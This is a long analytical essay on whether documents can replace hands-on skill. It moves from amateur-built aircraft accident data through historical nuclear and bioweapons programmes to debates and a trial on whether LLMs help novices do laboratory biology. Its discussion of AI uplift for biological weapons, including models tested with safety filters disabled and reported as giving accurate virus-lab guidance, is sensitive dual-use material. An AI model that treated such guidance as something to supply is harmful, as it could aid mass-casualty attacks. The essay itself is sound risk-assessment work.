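One of these aircraft, a fast two-seater called a Lancair 235, had flown 1,131 hours since 1990. Its new owner reportedly hadn't flown it in the 11 months since he bought it. A witness saw it roll from side to side a few feet above the runway, clear a row of hangars by about ten feet and dive into trees. The crash killed the pilot. The aircraft may have developed a fault while it stood idle, but the original builder's work had lasted two decades.

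Experience in other aircraft doesn't seem to be enough. From 2001 to 2010, pilots who had accidents in amateur-built aircraft had more total experience than those who had accidents in factory-built aircraft (a median of 1,000 hours against 810), but less experience in the type they crashed (61 hours against 152). This fits the first-flight figures well, but it doesn't prove that inexperience caused the accidents, because people who own unusual aircraft and fly them less would have fewer hours in type anyway.

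Used aircraft made up 55% of the 2011 accident aircraft but 27% of the finished aircraft in the EAA survey. If the survey represented the whole fleet, used aircraft would have had accidents about three times as often as those still with their builders. It probably didn't, because the EAA and Van's promoted it and builders may have been more eager to answer. The NTSB wrote in the full study that it couldn't tell whether buyers faced a higher risk than builders. In its short summary for owners, however, it wrote that later owners had a higher accident rate in their early flights, a claim it attributed to the FAA in the full study.

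Buyers also lack information that the builder could have written down. During the test period, builders are supposed to work out how the aircraft behaves and record this in a flight manual, but not all do. One pilot crashed in March 2011 while taking a used amphibious aeroplane to an auction. The aeroplane had no checklist, and nothing in the cockpit showed the speeds he needed. Such information is what Collins calls relational knowledge, and the first owner could have passed it on in a few pages. Wanttaja supported better manuals but pointed out that some people who build from plans would find writing a manual harder than building the aircraft.

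Training in the same type of aircraft could help both buyers and builders. The NTSB noted that 58% of builders in the survey had trained for their new aircraft before its first flight, but found evidence of a training requirement for only 19 of the 227 accident pilots (8%). It concluded that untrained pilots were over-represented in the accidents. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the 8% covers only pilots who were required to train, and many pilots train voluntarily.

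The survey allows a fairer comparison. Insurers had required training for about a third of all builders (37% of kit builders, 15% of plans builders and 3% of those with original designs). Only 9 of the 102 builders in the accident group reported such a requirement. The difference is still large and in the same direction, although investigators could easily have missed some requirements when the pilot had died.

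The survey also allows a rough comparison of the safety of plans-built and kit-built aircraft. Plans-built aircraft were 19% of the finished aircraft in the survey and 19% of the accident aircraft still with their builders. There is therefore no sign that they crash more often, even though their builders do more of the work and are less likely to train before the first flight. With only 19 such accidents, though, a 50% difference could easily go undetected. Plans-built aircraft might also have more accidents per flight hour if they fly less. And plans builders who finish may be more skilled than the average kit builder, in which case the drawings would explain little of their safety record.

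### Help and inspection during the build

Of the 102 owners who had built their accident aircraft, 25% said they had received no help. Only 24% reported that an expert had inspected their work during the build. The experts included mechanics, FAA representatives and the EAA's Technical Counselors, who are experienced volunteers.

These percentages can't show whether help prevents accidents, because they describe only people who had one. Let a be the share of accident builders who had no help and b the share of all builders who had none. Then

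accident rate without help / accident rate with help = [a / (1 − a)] / [b / (1 − b)]

Unaided builders made 25% of the aircraft that crashed. How their crash rate compares with that of other builders depends on their share of all amateur-built aircraft. If they built 10% of all such aircraft, theirs crashed three times as often as the others. If they built 25%, the two groups' aircraft crashed equally often, and if they built 50%, theirs crashed only a third as often.

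The survey doesn't give b. The NTSB's chart of the results counts every source of help a builder named, so it shows 5,288 mentions of help for kit builders, who described fewer than 3,000 projects. A builder who had help from a friend and a mechanic is counted twice, and one who had no help isn't counted.

The chart does allow a comparison for individual sources of help. If each builder named Technical Counselors no more than once, counselors helped about 43% of the builders in the survey but only 14% of those in the accident group. By the same formula, people who had no help from a counselor crashed more than four times as often. An effect that large is hard to believe, especially since fatal accidents most often begin with the pilot losing control, which a volunteer inspecting the workmanship would do little to prevent.

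The two sets of figures are probably not comparable. The EAA invited its own members to take the survey, and they are the people most likely to use its counselors. The accident investigators had limited information about how people had built their aircraft, and some of the builders had died. The inspection figures have the same weakness. About 45% of kit builders in the survey said a counselor had inspected their work, while 24% of the builders of the accident aircraft reported an inspection by any expert.

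Even perfect figures would not prove that a lack of help caused accidents, because builders who invite inspections may also fly more carefully. The survey gives weak evidence that accident builders had less help, and weaker evidence that the lack of help caused their accidents. The two groups barely differed in how often builders made the first flight themselves. Among accident builders for whom investigators knew the answer, 84% had done so, compared with 79% in the survey.

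### Countries that inspect earlier

Canada checks amateur builders much earlier than the United States does. A Canadian builder must declare the project before starting and have the structure inspected before covering it, while the workmanship is still visible. At the final inspection, the builder must report the results of a fuel-flow test. Britain puts more emphasis on test flying. The NTSB describes British rules under which a government test pilot had to approve the test programme and the person who would fly it, and later accept the results.

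The NTSB cited both countries in support of stricter US rules but, as Wanttaja pointed out, it didn't compare their accident rates with the American one. Without those rates, nobody can tell whether the extra checks save lives. The United States also required an inspection before covering until 1990, but researchers can't compare accident rates before and after the change because the FAA's separate figures for amateur-built flying hours begin only in 1993.

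The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) calculated that between 1988 and 2010, amateur-built aircraft in Australia had three times as many accidents per hour flown as comparable factory-built aircraft, and more than five times as many that caused death or serious injury. The ratio for all accidents is close to the American one. The ratio for serious accidents is harder to compare because the American figure covers only fatal accidents.

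Inspecting an aircraft before its structure is covered would mostly catch structural mistakes, which lead to only a small share of accidents. It might prevent some of the airframe failures in the 2025 study, which ends with the question of whether amateur building needs more oversight. But it would not prevent a stall on the first take-off, and it could miss a fuel fitting that the builder attaches later.

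### The record since 2012

The EAA publicises annual totals of fatal accidents, which are not adjusted for how much people flew. The table combines several announcements, including two from AviationPros, *EAA Reports Major Improvement For Amateur-Built Aircraft Safety in 2013* (2013) and *Amateur-Built Aircraft Accident Totals Drop to Historic Lows*. The total for 2020 comes from AOPA, those for 2022 and 2023 from one EAA announcement, and the preliminary total for 2024 from another. The latest total is from EAA (2026). US fiscal years end in September.

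| Fiscal year | Fatal amateur-built accidents |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 50 |
| 2013 | 35 |
| 2014 | 51 |
| 2015 | 40 |
| 2016 | 33 |
| 2017 | 27 |
| 2020 | 32 |
| 2022 | 39 |
| 2023 | 28 |
| 2024 | 29 |
| 2025 | 29 |

Fatal accidents fell from an average of 44 a year in 2012–2015 to 29 in 2023–2025, which is too big a drop to be chance. Most of the improvement had come by 2017. A single year's count is less informative, because if the true average is 30, chance alone could easily produce anything from 20 to 40. The EAA credits its safety programmes and says that flying hours increased while fatal accidents fell. The programmes may have helped, but the totals don't show how much of the drop was due to them rather than to better kits, better instruments or other changes.

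Amateur-built aircraft flew about 900,000 hours in 2010. If they flew at least that much in fiscal 2025, the 29 fatal accidents that year would give a rate of no more than about 3.2 per 100,000 hours, down from 5.27.

General aviation as a whole has also become safer. GAJSC's *FlySafe Flyer Winter 2026* (2026), a newsletter from a joint government and industry safety committee, gives a provisional 2025 rate of 0.61 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, the lowest on record. The committee's *FlySafe Flyer Summer 2026* (2026) puts the rate for fiscal 2026 at 0.52 as of late August. These figures include many kinds of aircraft that the NTSB left out of its comparison, so they don't show the exact size of the current gap. But to match a rate of 0.61 with 29 fatal accidents, amateur-built aircraft would have had to fly about 4.8 million hours, more than five times their 2010 total.

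Amateur-built aircraft's share of fatal general aviation accidents has changed little, from 21% in 2011 to about 18% in 2024. AIN's *AOPA Air Safety Institute Reports Lower GA Accident Rates for 2024* (2026) gives 164 fatal general aviation accidents for 2024, and 29 fatal accidents involved amateur-built aircraft in that fiscal year. The 18% is approximate because the two counts cover slightly different months and may define general aviation differently. The similar shares suggest that amateur-built aircraft have become safer at roughly the same pace as other general aviation aircraft, without closing much of the safety gap.

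## Whether documents were enough to build weapons

Amateur aircraft builders can phone the designer, look over a friend's aeroplane and order the parts they can't make. People who build weapons mostly work in secret and have fewer people to ask. But some have had excellent documents, either stolen or supplied by the original designers, and their experience shows how much those documents helped.

Nearly all the published history is about governments with money and large staffs, while the current argument about AI is mostly about individuals and small groups. People who doubt that documents are enough therefore rely on the experience of states that struggled, while their opponents rely heavily on the case of one man who succeeded.

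### A factory with the full protocol

*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2026) describes the Soviet government's effort to have other sites produce a biological weapon developed at an institute in Russia. One site, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, received extensive protocols and samples, but its staff could not make the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work alongside them. Stepnogorsk took five years to achieve production, and the result differed from the original. Staff producing a second Soviet weapon also needed its designers on site.

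The protocol was not enough for the staff at Stepnogorsk, though they were a team with some expertise. They also had help from the designers, who were officially on their side, unlike some of the scientists whom the TEA laser builders visited. Even after the designers filled the gaps in the staff's knowledge, the site needed three more years of experiments to adapt the process to its own equipment, expertise and surroundings. If those three years are part of the five-year delay, as the account seems to mean, most of the delay came after the designers had started helping.

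*Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), an earlier book by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, gives reasons to think that missing skill caused only part of the delay. It compares the Soviet programme with those of the United States, Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) discuss the book, mostly with admiration, in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*. Lynn Eden's introduction says that the Soviet programme's problems included rigid central planning, shortages, political interference and secrecy, and that these led people to concentrate on "correct" procedures and even to fake results. A factory run this way would be slow to solve any problem, even with perfect instructions.

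The Soviet program also had a demanding aim. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, which examines a former Soviet production site in Kazakhstan, concludes that making a "militarily useful" weapon can't be reduced to money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure. An army wants a weapon it can produce in volume, store, and use predictably without harming its own troops. Someone with a cruder aim could skip some of this work, so the Soviet delay doesn't show how long a cruder project would take.

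### Copying the atomic bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi made the best-known argument that weapons depend on tacit knowledge in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They used the history of nuclear programmes and interviews with American weapons designers to argue that the claim "you can't uninvent the bomb" is largely wrong.

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article about this work, Mackenzie and Spinardi recall that physicists on the wartime Manhattan Project expected the design to be the simple part. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

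In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb the Americans were about to test. Soviet designers, who included some of Europe's best physicists, set out to copy it. Stalin gave the work top priority, but it took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original.

That comparison doesn't show how much the documents helped, even though it makes them look almost worthless. To measure their help, we would need to know how long the same Soviet scientists would have taken without Fuchs. His documents saved two years if the scientists would otherwise have needed six, and none if they would have needed four. Mackenzie and Spinardi also acknowledge that the Soviet Union had to build a nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, which would have taken a long time even if every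 designer had known what to do.

Britain fits less neatly into a simple contrast between documents and people. Several British scientists had worked on the American bomb, and Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, notes that Britain had access to Fuchs himself, while the Soviet Union had only what he passed on. A US law of 1946 then cut the British off from their American sources. They began by trying to copy the American bomb, but took longer than the Manhattan Project had and ended up with a significantly different design. If contact with experienced people had been the main thing other countries lacked, Britain should have been much quicker. Some of its delay must have had other causes, such as having to build its own industry and adapt the design to its own requirements.

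When the Americans opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952, its designers had access to all of Los Alamos's explicit knowledge, but their first two tests failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. A lack of money, secrecy between countries and poor documents can't explain these failures. But the designers had deliberately tried something completely different from the Los Alamos weapons, so they weren't following a proven plan. Their failures show that expert knowledge on paper did not prepare them for a new design, but they don't show that a faithful copy would have failed.

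Dennis gives two further examples, on thinner evidence. According to news reports, China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb and some of the necessary material in 1982, but Dennis thinks this did little to speed up the Pakistani programme. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan later offered Libya a complete production system. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it, but this was never tested because the Libyans apparently never received the whole system.

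### Can a country forget how?

If a skill exists only in people, it can disappear with them. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed designers at both American weapons laboratories, who insisted that their work still needed human judgement despite their large computer programs. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers in 1995, and that number was falling as people retired. Dennis says it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer. If design work stopped for a generation, nobody would be left to train the next group, and rebuilding the weapons would be closer to inventing them again than to copying them.

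MacKenzie and Spinardi say this would be uninvention only in an "important (though qualified) sense", because the physics textbooks would survive. The idea persists in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023), which lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

Such forgetting has happened on a small scale. In the early 2000s the United States tried to resume making a material for its Trident warheads, after the end of the Cold War had thinned out its specialists. Alex Spelling, who reviewed *Barriers to Bioweapons*, says that the loss of skills caused problems and rising costs, even though the country was repeating its own past work and had its own records. However, the trouble lay in again meeting the very strict requirements for a modern warhead.

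The designers' testimony has a similar limit. Experts have an interest in being thought irreplaceable, and the designers were describing the judgement needed to refine advanced weapons. Mackenzie and Spinardi do not claim that every nuclear weapon needs this judgement. They say their research does not rule out people building a crude device fairly quickly by taking short cuts, and that South Africa had to some extent done this.

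### Where states found the people

At the end of the Cold War, Western governments feared that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) found that no mass exodus followed, and that successful nuclear states had almost never recruited foreigners for significant parts of their programmes. These states used their own scientists, many of whom they had first sent abroad for training, often in civilian nuclear research. For example, five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States.

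These scientists mostly learned general skills in a related field and worked out the rest at home, without an expert who had built the weapon. Dennis makes the same point about the American pioneers. Nobody had built an atomic bomb by 1942, but the Manhattan Project could draw on decades of experimental physics and chemistry, and on the electronics that many of its physicists had learned as teenage radio hobbyists.

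Carrigan also describes how Iran solved one problem by trial and error. Its engineers had plenty of written information about a piece of equipment, but many of the machines they built destroyed themselves because the engineers had overlooked a detail of workshop practice. They found the cause without outside help, though it took a number of machines and probably some weeks of work. A person with one machine and no engineering background might never have found it.

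Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper". Without it, a programme fails more often in its early stages, costs more and takes longer. This fits the nuclear cases well, since the Soviet Union, Britain, Livermore and Pakistan all eventually succeeded. But all four could keep going after early failures. A slower project may never finish if its builders have a small budget or will attract attention after one accident.

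### Three physicists and a library

The strongest historical evidence for the power of documents also comes from Livermore. In 1964 the laboratory asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only published sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. American analysts worried at the time about which countries would get the bomb next, so the project became known as the Nth Country Experiment.

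Livermore carefully isolated the three men, according to records published by the National Security Archive (2025). They had to avoid classified information, though they could use the laboratory's computers and get unclassified technical help. They could communicate only in writing with the committee that supervised them, because an expert's facial expression might have given them a hint. These rules made the experiment an unusually strict test of what people can learn from text.

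Livermore expected the work to take a year, but it took about three and ended with a "hypothetical test" of the design in April 1967. Dobson and Selden then gave secret briefings at government offices. They did not learn that the design would have worked until after their final briefing at Livermore. According to Dobson, James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited their report, told them that the explosion would have been of roughly the same order as the one at Hiroshima.

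This result limits the uninvention argument. Able people could recover a basic design from the open literature without anyone telling them how. Unlike the wartime physicists, they already knew that a bomb was possible and had 20 more years of published research to read.

However, the three physicists were all in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and Livermore selected its postdoctoral staff for proven ability to do independent research. When someone asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. A group of average graduates might have taken longer or failed.

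The experiment also ended with a plausible plan, and nobody built the weapon. Two or three people could do the design work, but production would have needed a factory, and the report's cost estimate assumed running costs that included salaries for several hundred people. Frank said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer.

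Livermore's experts were probably good judges of the plan, since by 1967 they had years of real tests to compare it with. They were much better placed to judge than readers of Mignet's Flying Flea book. But the laboratory's own early designers had also expected two weapons to work that then failed, so a favourable review can't replace a test.

Dobson and Selden both later worried about what their success implied for terrorism. Selden thought a terrorist group could build a nuclear weapon "if they're really technically savvy and have a lot of resources". Both conditions are demanding, and better documents would help with only part of the technical skill.

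### Brent and McKelvey's case

Biological weapons don't need the same rare materials or huge factories as nuclear ones, so a lack of skill might be a more important obstacle. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments of AI have relied on this obstacle too much. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Safety assessments assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, which an AI model can't supply.
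2. But people without formal training have completed complex technical projects. The main example is a lone attacker in Norway in 2011.
3. Scientists have also documented how to construct viruses, which suggests that text can convey this kind of work.
4. What people call tacit knowledge therefore breaks down into "elements of success", such as obtaining supplies and carrying out procedures, and people can describe each of these in words.
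5. AI models can provide such descriptions. Brent and McKelvey held conversations with three models from 2024 about a laboratory task with a known virus, and judged the guidance accurate.
6. AI models can therefore already guide a motivated person in developing a biological weapon, and the assessments underestimate the risk.

An earlier version, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, adds that existing tests overlook how AI could help people who already have some skill as well as those who have none. This is a good point that doesn't depend on the rest of the argument.

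In a 2026 article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley challenges different steps of the same argument. She objects that AI-written instructions still need adapting to local conditions, that beginners can't judge whether the advice is right, that skill lies in teams and organisations as well as individuals, and that a weapon requires many stages of work. Some of these objections are stronger than others.

### The man in Norway

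The 2011 attacker had no scientific training, but he learned from material on the internet and, working alone, built and used a bomb. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on Brent and McKelvey's paper, notes that they spend a whole chapter on him. His case is a counterexample to the claim that an untrained person can never complete a difficult and dangerous technical project from written sources. It also counts against the idea that one person can't manage every stage, from the first plan to the attack.

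According to the commentary, he had to deal with practical constraints, choose between alternatives and repeatedly solve unexpected problems, and following written instructions was not enough. So he seems to have acquired skill by practice, as the Iranian engineers did. His case is good evidence that someone can gain tacit knowledge without a teacher, but it does little to show that the project could be done without such knowledge.

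What an AI would change depends on whether text alone was enough. If it was, a better text would make the project easy for anyone who could read. If people also needed persistence, that would still limit how many succeed, and the AI would matter mainly by reducing the number of failed attempts. The risk is real even in that case, because some people are persistent.

One success also says very little about the chance of success. Researchers chose this case because the man succeeded, and nobody knows how many people tried something similar, failed and told no one. If each of N people independently has a probability p of succeeding, the probability that at least one of them does is

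1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each person has a 1% chance of success and 100 people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. A single success is therefore compatible with a 99% failure rate among many people or a much higher success rate among a few, so it can't be used to estimate the next person's odds. A low success rate is still dangerous, since one success in a hundred attempts can kill many people.

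The case also concerns a different kind of weapon. Brent and McKelvey maintain that the attacker's operations were easily more complex than laboratory work with animal viruses. They may be right about the number and intricacy of the steps, but a short procedure can be harder than a long one if the worker can't see his mistakes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that living organisms are sensitive to handling and contamination, and that even the American and Soviet programmes sometimes faced contamination problems they couldn't solve. Comparing complexity therefore doesn't settle whether someone who succeeded at one kind of work would have succeeded at the other.

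### From describing a skill to having it

The weakest step in Brent and McKelvey's argument is the inference that if people can describe a skill, others can learn it from the description. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle from Polanyi's one-line formula, for example. The commentary reports that they define tacit knowledge as knowledge that people can't easily articulate, and adds that anything somebody puts into words is then no longer tacit. By this definition, a good enough description of every element would leave no tacit knowledge at all.

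Brent and McKelvey could reply that few of their elements depend on skills that are hard to put into words, such as riding a bicycle. Much of a technical project is planning, buying things, keeping records and working out why something went wrong, and words can help with all of these. This is plausible, since Turner's aircraft builder, Tom, had the manuals but was stuck until she helped him write a schedule. How much of a project is like that, and how much depends on trained hands or eyes, is an empirical question that listing the elements can't answer.

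The published accounts of virus construction have the same problem. They show that scientists can write the work down, and trained readers may well be able to follow them. But they are written for readers who already have certain skills. They don't show whether an untrained reader could learn those skills from the text, or from an AI that explained it patiently, and the argument depends on that.

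Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that scientists working side by side can put some of their tacit knowledge into words, but objects that other kinds remain. Individuals have personal skills, some of them unconscious. Teams have what she calls communal knowledge, which no member fully possesses and which tends to vanish when the team splits up. Organisations have work habits that help or hinder learning. She argues that no one person can have all of this knowledge, but that anyone who wants to repeat or adapt past work needs all of it.

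This explains well why states found it hard to move a large programme from one place to another, but it is less convincing as a general rule. When a project needs 200 people, a great deal of knowledge must be spread among them. Someone who can manage a project alone, like the man in Norway, who had no organisation, has no team knowledge to lose. The objection therefore holds for a small biological project only if it really needs a team, and the history of large state programmes can't establish that.

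### Advice that the reader can't check

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that a beginner can't tell good AI advice from bad. She cites experiments in which AI-written protocols and troubleshooting advice contained critical errors that a non-expert would have missed. Even a flawless answer would be only text, which experts still have to check in the laboratory.

Her point about errors was stronger when models made more of them. Brent and McKelvey used models from 2024, and newer ones are much more capable, so they probably make fewer such mistakes. A beginner also doesn't always need to recognise bad advice in advance, because if he can see that an attempt has failed, he can report the result and ask again. Bad advice is more serious when failure is ambiguous, as it was for the Glasgow physicists, or when a mistake injures the person making it.

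The objection about local conditions is harder to answer. A protocol describes what worked in one place, and someone elsewhere will have different equipment, supplies and experience. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this is one reason export controls work. They force a secret programme to buy from many suppliers and then spend time making mismatched items work together. Unlike a printed protocol, an AI can ask what the user has and adjust its advice. But users can report only what they notice, and the early TEA laser builders had no reason to mention the length of a wire.

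Brent and McKelvey's conversations could not test either problem, because they were written tests in which experts asked the questions. Even if every answer was correct, the conversations don't show what a novice would have asked or understood.

The conversations also covered only part of the work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that a biological agent is not yet a weapon, and that the later stages need different skills and give the project more chances to fail. She criticises most assessments for concentrating on the first stage. Brent and McKelvey partly meet this criticism, because their list of elements is meant to cover the whole project, but their evidence about what AI models can do covers only part of it. To conclude that a model can guide someone to a weapon, they have to assume that its guidance would be just as good for the stages they didn't test, and that one person could put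 all the stages together.

### Why state programmes failed

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's historical evidence needs the same scrutiny. The biological programmes of Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, which she describes as failures, make the work look very hard, but Philip Egert's review of her book lists many causes besides missing skill. Leaders chose staff for loyalty instead of ability and ruled them by fear, and the need to avoid detection led to badly designed organisations.

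According to another reviewer, Jacques Hymans, Iraq began with a reasonably strong scientific base, but the regime soon replaced professional scientists with party loyalists. The government had therefore got rid of many of the people who might have turned explicit knowledge into a weapon, so the result alone doesn't show that the Iraqis were incapable of it.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would regard these explanations as compatible. She argues that expertise grows only in organisations that allow people to learn, and that secrecy and fear prevent this. Any group planning an attack has to work in secret, so secrecy would hinder its learning too. Bad management is less universal. A small group whose members trust one another might avoid many of the problems that large state programmes had, though it would also have less money and fewer people to learn from.

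Hymans's most important criticism is that the book never defines success. He disputes the description of the South African programme as a failure, because it supplied weapons for assassinations, which was mainly what its leaders had asked for. The programme might well have failed at something more ambitious, but he argues that a government with more ambitious aims would have organised it differently.

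The Soviet programme was also more dangerous than its delays suggest. By Hymans's account, a leak from a Soviet facility in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if conditions had been worse. The programme was then still years away from large-scale tests of what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts as a finished weapon. It was already extremely dangerous while it was failing by its own military standards, so measuring success by what an army would accept can make a programme look much safer than it is.

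Hymans nevertheless agrees with the book's main conclusion. He calls the idea of a lone terrorist making a true weapon of mass destruction in a basement "a complete Hollywood fantasy". He wrote this in 2016, before the current AI models, and he bases his confidence on the same state programmes whose lessons he questions. Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, wondered how the Soviet programme had produced anything useful with so many problems, so he thought it a poor test of whether new biological techniques could lead to new weapons.

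### Techniques that stop needing an expert

Even if the need for tacit knowledge stopped people in the past, it may not always do so. Dennis gives two civilian examples. In the 1930s, laboratories that wanted to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often needed to hire someone who had worked with its inventor at Berkeley, even though his group had published many papers. Companies now sell particle accelerators for industrial use. When scientists first copied DNA in the laboratory, each group depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make the method work, but today they use a standard machine.

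Eden raised the same possibility in her introduction to the reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book. She asked whether its claims would hold for gene editing, which had become much easier while the book was nearing completion. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered in 2026 that people have made such predictions about every new biological technology since the 1980s, and that access to technology has not been the main obstacle. The history of these predictions is a reason to be sceptical of the next one. But it doesn't rule out a technology that removes enough of the difficulty, especially since a technique that has become routine requires less of the skill that used to be a barrier to using it.

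Unlike a standard machine, an AI that only gives advice doesn't do the physical work. It would most likely help with the trial and error that builders in so many of these cases needed even with the documents. The Iranian engineers lost weeks and a number of machines before they found their mistake. An AI that suggested the right cause on the first day would have prevented most of those losses, even though it had no tacit skill to pass on. If it had suggested ten plausible but wrong causes, it might have slowed them down overall.

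Neither side has proposed research that would show how often each of these happens to a novice. Brent and McKelvey want better benchmarks for models' guidance, but these would still be written tests. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants researchers to observe scientists who use AI in real experiments, which would include the physical work but not novices. Randomised trials in which novices do harmless laboratory tasks come closer to measuring this.

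## Trials of AI help for laboratory novices

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, trying to teach themselves molecular biology. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the best large language models (LLMs) of the time, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of this trial, the largest public test of whether AI helps beginners do hands-on laboratory work. People with AI were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks, although that result is less conclusive than it sounds.

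### Eight weeks without a teacher

The novices attempted five tasks: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus made up the "core sequence", which stood in for the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. To complete it, a participant had to succeed at all three.

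The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how to do it. They provided safety training, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials, some of them unnecessary. Nobody showed the novices how the machines worked or answered technical questions. The novices could attempt each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

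All participants had four hours of training in how to use AI before being randomly assigned to groups. The AI group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off. The organisers blocked AI for the internet group, including the AI summaries in search engines. Four of the 76 people in that group admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

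The success rates don't show what a novice could do alone at home. Participants didn't have to find money, a room or suppliers, or use the product of one task in the next. They were also promising beginners. Most were undergraduates, half were in a biological science, and those who took a reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, against a general average of 100. On the other hand, they had only 156 hours, and a determined person could take longer.

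### Four finishers against five

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. If two more people with AI had finished, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate.

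Hong and colleagues correctly describe this as "no significant difference", which means that chance could easily have produced the gap. It doesn't mean that AI had no effect. To see how easily the trial could have missed one, it helps to look at the odds of success, which are the number of successes for each failure:

odds = p / (1 − p)

Without AI, five people succeeded and 71 failed, so the odds of success were about 0.07. Doubling the odds to 0.14 would give a success rate of about 12%. A trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

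The trial gives stronger evidence against very large effects. The confidence interval for the change in completion rate runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9. When the researchers chose the size of the trial, they assumed that AI would raise the completion rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, a gain of nearly 22 points. A gain that large is now hard to believe for mid-2025 models and beginners like these.

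### Where AI helped

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. That isn't strong evidence by itself, because if each task were a coin toss, the AI group would lead on at least four about 19% of the time.

The table shows the size of the differences on the core tasks, alongside the assumptions the researchers had made from pilot simulations.

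| Task | Assumed without AI | Assumed with AI | Actual without AI | Actual with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The researchers had expected AI to help most with assembling DNA and little with growing cells. Instead, the AI group did slightly worse at assembling DNA and had its largest lead in growing cells. This is odd if the need for tacit skill limits AI's usefulness, because growing cells requires clean handling and judging by sight whether the cells are healthy, while assembling DNA begins with a problem that can be solved entirely on a computer.

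AI probably helped people grow cells, though the lead could still be luck. Chance alone would produce one at least that large about 6% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% cut-off. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and passed the cut-off. But the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and they looked only for benefits, which makes it easier to find one. People with AI also succeeded about six days earlier on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four.

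AI users also got further before failing. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group got that far. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17, presumably because it divided the tasks differently.) This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the steps aren't independent. Someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also reached the first four, so a few extra people who start a task can put their group ahead at every step. Helping more people start and continue is still a benefit, though perhaps a small one.

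To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related but not identical, so tasks with many successes help to estimate the effect on tasks with few. For a "typical" task of this kind, the model gives a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.)

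This is the best single estimate from the trial, but the researchers chose the method after they had seen how few people finished. The estimate also depends on the tasks being similar enough to combine. For the core sequence, the model gives a risk ratio of 1.32, even though fewer people with AI completed it. The model's figure is more optimistic because it treats AI's apparent help with tasks such as growing cells as evidence that AI helps with the whole sequence. If AI was useful for one kind of task and misleading for another, the average is not a good estimate of its effect on either.

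### Learning a tacit skill from the internet

More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks and without a teacher. Hong and colleagues write that this was much higher than anticipated and that it challenges the belief that the task is hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Their planning figure of 53% was almost exactly right, so the result can't have surprised everyone. It is still good evidence that a motivated student with a laboratory and an internet connection can learn some skills that people usually learn in person.

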